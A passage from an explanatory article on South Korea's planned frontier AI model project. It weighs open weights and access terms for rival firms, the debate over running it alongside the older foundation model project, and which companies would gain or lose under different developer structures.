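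On 6 October the lawmaker Park Jeong-ha told Bae that some people feared an "AI Daejang-dong", as 서 and 안 reported in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"* (2026). Daejang-dong is a district near Seoul where private partners made huge profits from a public development project. Bae answered that the older AI project had produced results and included many start-ups. That is a fair defence of the older project, but it does not settle what the frontier developer will owe anyone else.

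Open weights would be the condition that helps other firms most, because any Korean company could then adapt the model and keep using it if the developer failed. A closed frontier model would be less open than K-EXAONE 2.5, which LG, a finalist, built with much less state support and already gives away.

Small firms might still be unable to run the model. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up one terabyte of memory. That fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, which would cost almost 1.4 billion won (about $1 million) at about 170 million won per GPU. A start-up could rent such a server by the hour but would pay for idle time whenever it had few users.

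Cheap access through the developer's own service would suit these firms better. The ministry could require a low price for start-ups and universities, or a fixed number of free tokens each month. It would also need to bar the developer from discriminating against competitors, because a developer that sells its own applications could keep the best version for itself or raise the price once a rival succeeded.

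Open weights and cheap access both reduce what private investors can earn. The developer could limit the loss by waiting six months to release its newest model's weights, or by releasing a smaller version immediately. AI is advancing quickly enough that a six-month delay would protect much of the early income, and the model would still be useful to others when released.

The contract could also give other companies access to training data, if the licences allowed it, and to what the developer had learned. Reports on failed experiments might be especially useful, since they could help a small team avoid mistakes that had used up weeks of the developer's computing time. The developer would probably resist publishing them while the results could still help foreign competitors.

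### The argument over running two projects

Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University has made the most direct case against having two projects. He asked whether there is "really a need" to continue the older one once companies can use a frontier model, as Lee reported in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

Han Jun-ho, a lawmaker of the ruling Democratic Party, was more concerned with waste. *한준호 의원 "독파모·프론티어 AI, GPU·예산 중복 투입 막아야"* (한, 2026) reports that at the audit on 6 October, Han wanted the new project to use the older one's technology and staff, but told Bae that the state should not pay twice for GPUs and other costs in the same development process.

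Bae replied that the capabilities of the older national foundation model project would lead into the frontier model, but that the two projects were separate. Bae said the chips promised to the older project had not been enough to reach the world's best level, but that this did not mean the project had failed. In the September post, Bae had called the projects two pillars, one for breaking through technical limits and the other for spreading Korean AI through industry and society.

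Bae's point that many users do not need a huge model is convincing for tasks such as sorting faulty parts or summarising forms. But Bae admitted that many Korean workplaces use Chinese open-weight models. Whether or not a Korean frontier model appears, the finalists will have to win these users away from free products that already work.

A frontier developer can also make small models through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. This often gives better results than training the small model on ordinary text alone, which is why companies such as Google sell models in several sizes. If the Korean developer did the same, the finalists might have to compete with it in the market for cheaper models.

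The two projects are due to run side by side for most of 2027, but support for the finalists ends that December and the frontier model is unlikely to be ready before spring 2028. Lee Seong-yeob's objection is therefore a stronger argument against a new round of support after 2027 than against finishing the current one. Stopping now would save about 160 billion won, equal to 3.4 percent of what the state plans to invest in the frontier AI project, but would break a promise to the finalists.

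Han's concern would become a practical problem if a finalist won a place in the frontier AI project, because it could then have both 1,000 GPUs from the older project and a share of the new cluster for largely the same work. The ministry could ask the finalist to return those GPUs once the new project gives it enough chips, then offer them to the next team or to smaller firms, though this would not solve the shortage of experienced researchers.

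The two projects would be more useful to each other if the frontier developer let Korean companies train smaller models on its model's answers, which large foreign developers generally forbid. The finalists could then produce better industry models at low cost, and the two projects would be connected in practice, as Bae describes them. Private investors might object to helping competitors, so the ministry would have to write this permission into the call.

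### Who would gain and lose under each form

The ministry has not published an estimate of how the project would affect other firms. The comparison in the table is an analysis based on what each company sells and who would control the new model.

| Form of developer | Likely to gain most | Likely to lose most | Condition that would limit the damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One existing company | The winner, its affiliates and its suppliers | Other model developers | Equal prices and access for rivals |
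| Consortium | Members that get chips and keep their own models | Model developers outside the group | Open entry for new members |
| New jointly owned company | The founders, and service firms if it stays out of their markets | Model start-ups, inside or outside | Limits on selling applications and on one owner's control |

A win by an established company would be the worst result for its direct rivals. If LG won, SK Telecom and Naver would have to compete with a business group that had thousands of state-funded chips, and they might hesitate to buy its model for their own services. They would probably use foreign models or keep developing their own. A win by a start-up like Upstage or Motif would change the market more, but the start-up would need such large investors that it might not stay independent for long.

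A consortium would spread the benefits most widely among the large firms. Naver, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage could each keep their own model family and get access to more chips. South Korea would have more than one strong developer, but probably not the single concentrated effort the ministry wants. Start-ups might join as minor partners and find that the leaders kept the important work, so their contracts should state how much computing time each gets.

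A new jointly owned company could be the best supplier for firms that build services, because it would have no existing products to protect. But it could also reduce competition more than the other forms, because its founders might stop developing their own models and buy from it instead, leaving Motif and other independent developers with few large customers. If the founders included most of the country's leading developers, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which reviews mergers and some joint ventures, might have to examine the deal.

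Whichever of these forms the developer takes, universities would gain if it gave them chips and places for doctoral students, and would lose researchers if it did not. For companies that only use AI, the developer's form matters less than the price and quality of its model. If the Korean model disappoints, they can keep using Chinese or American ones, but the developer's shareholders, including the state, will not have that option.
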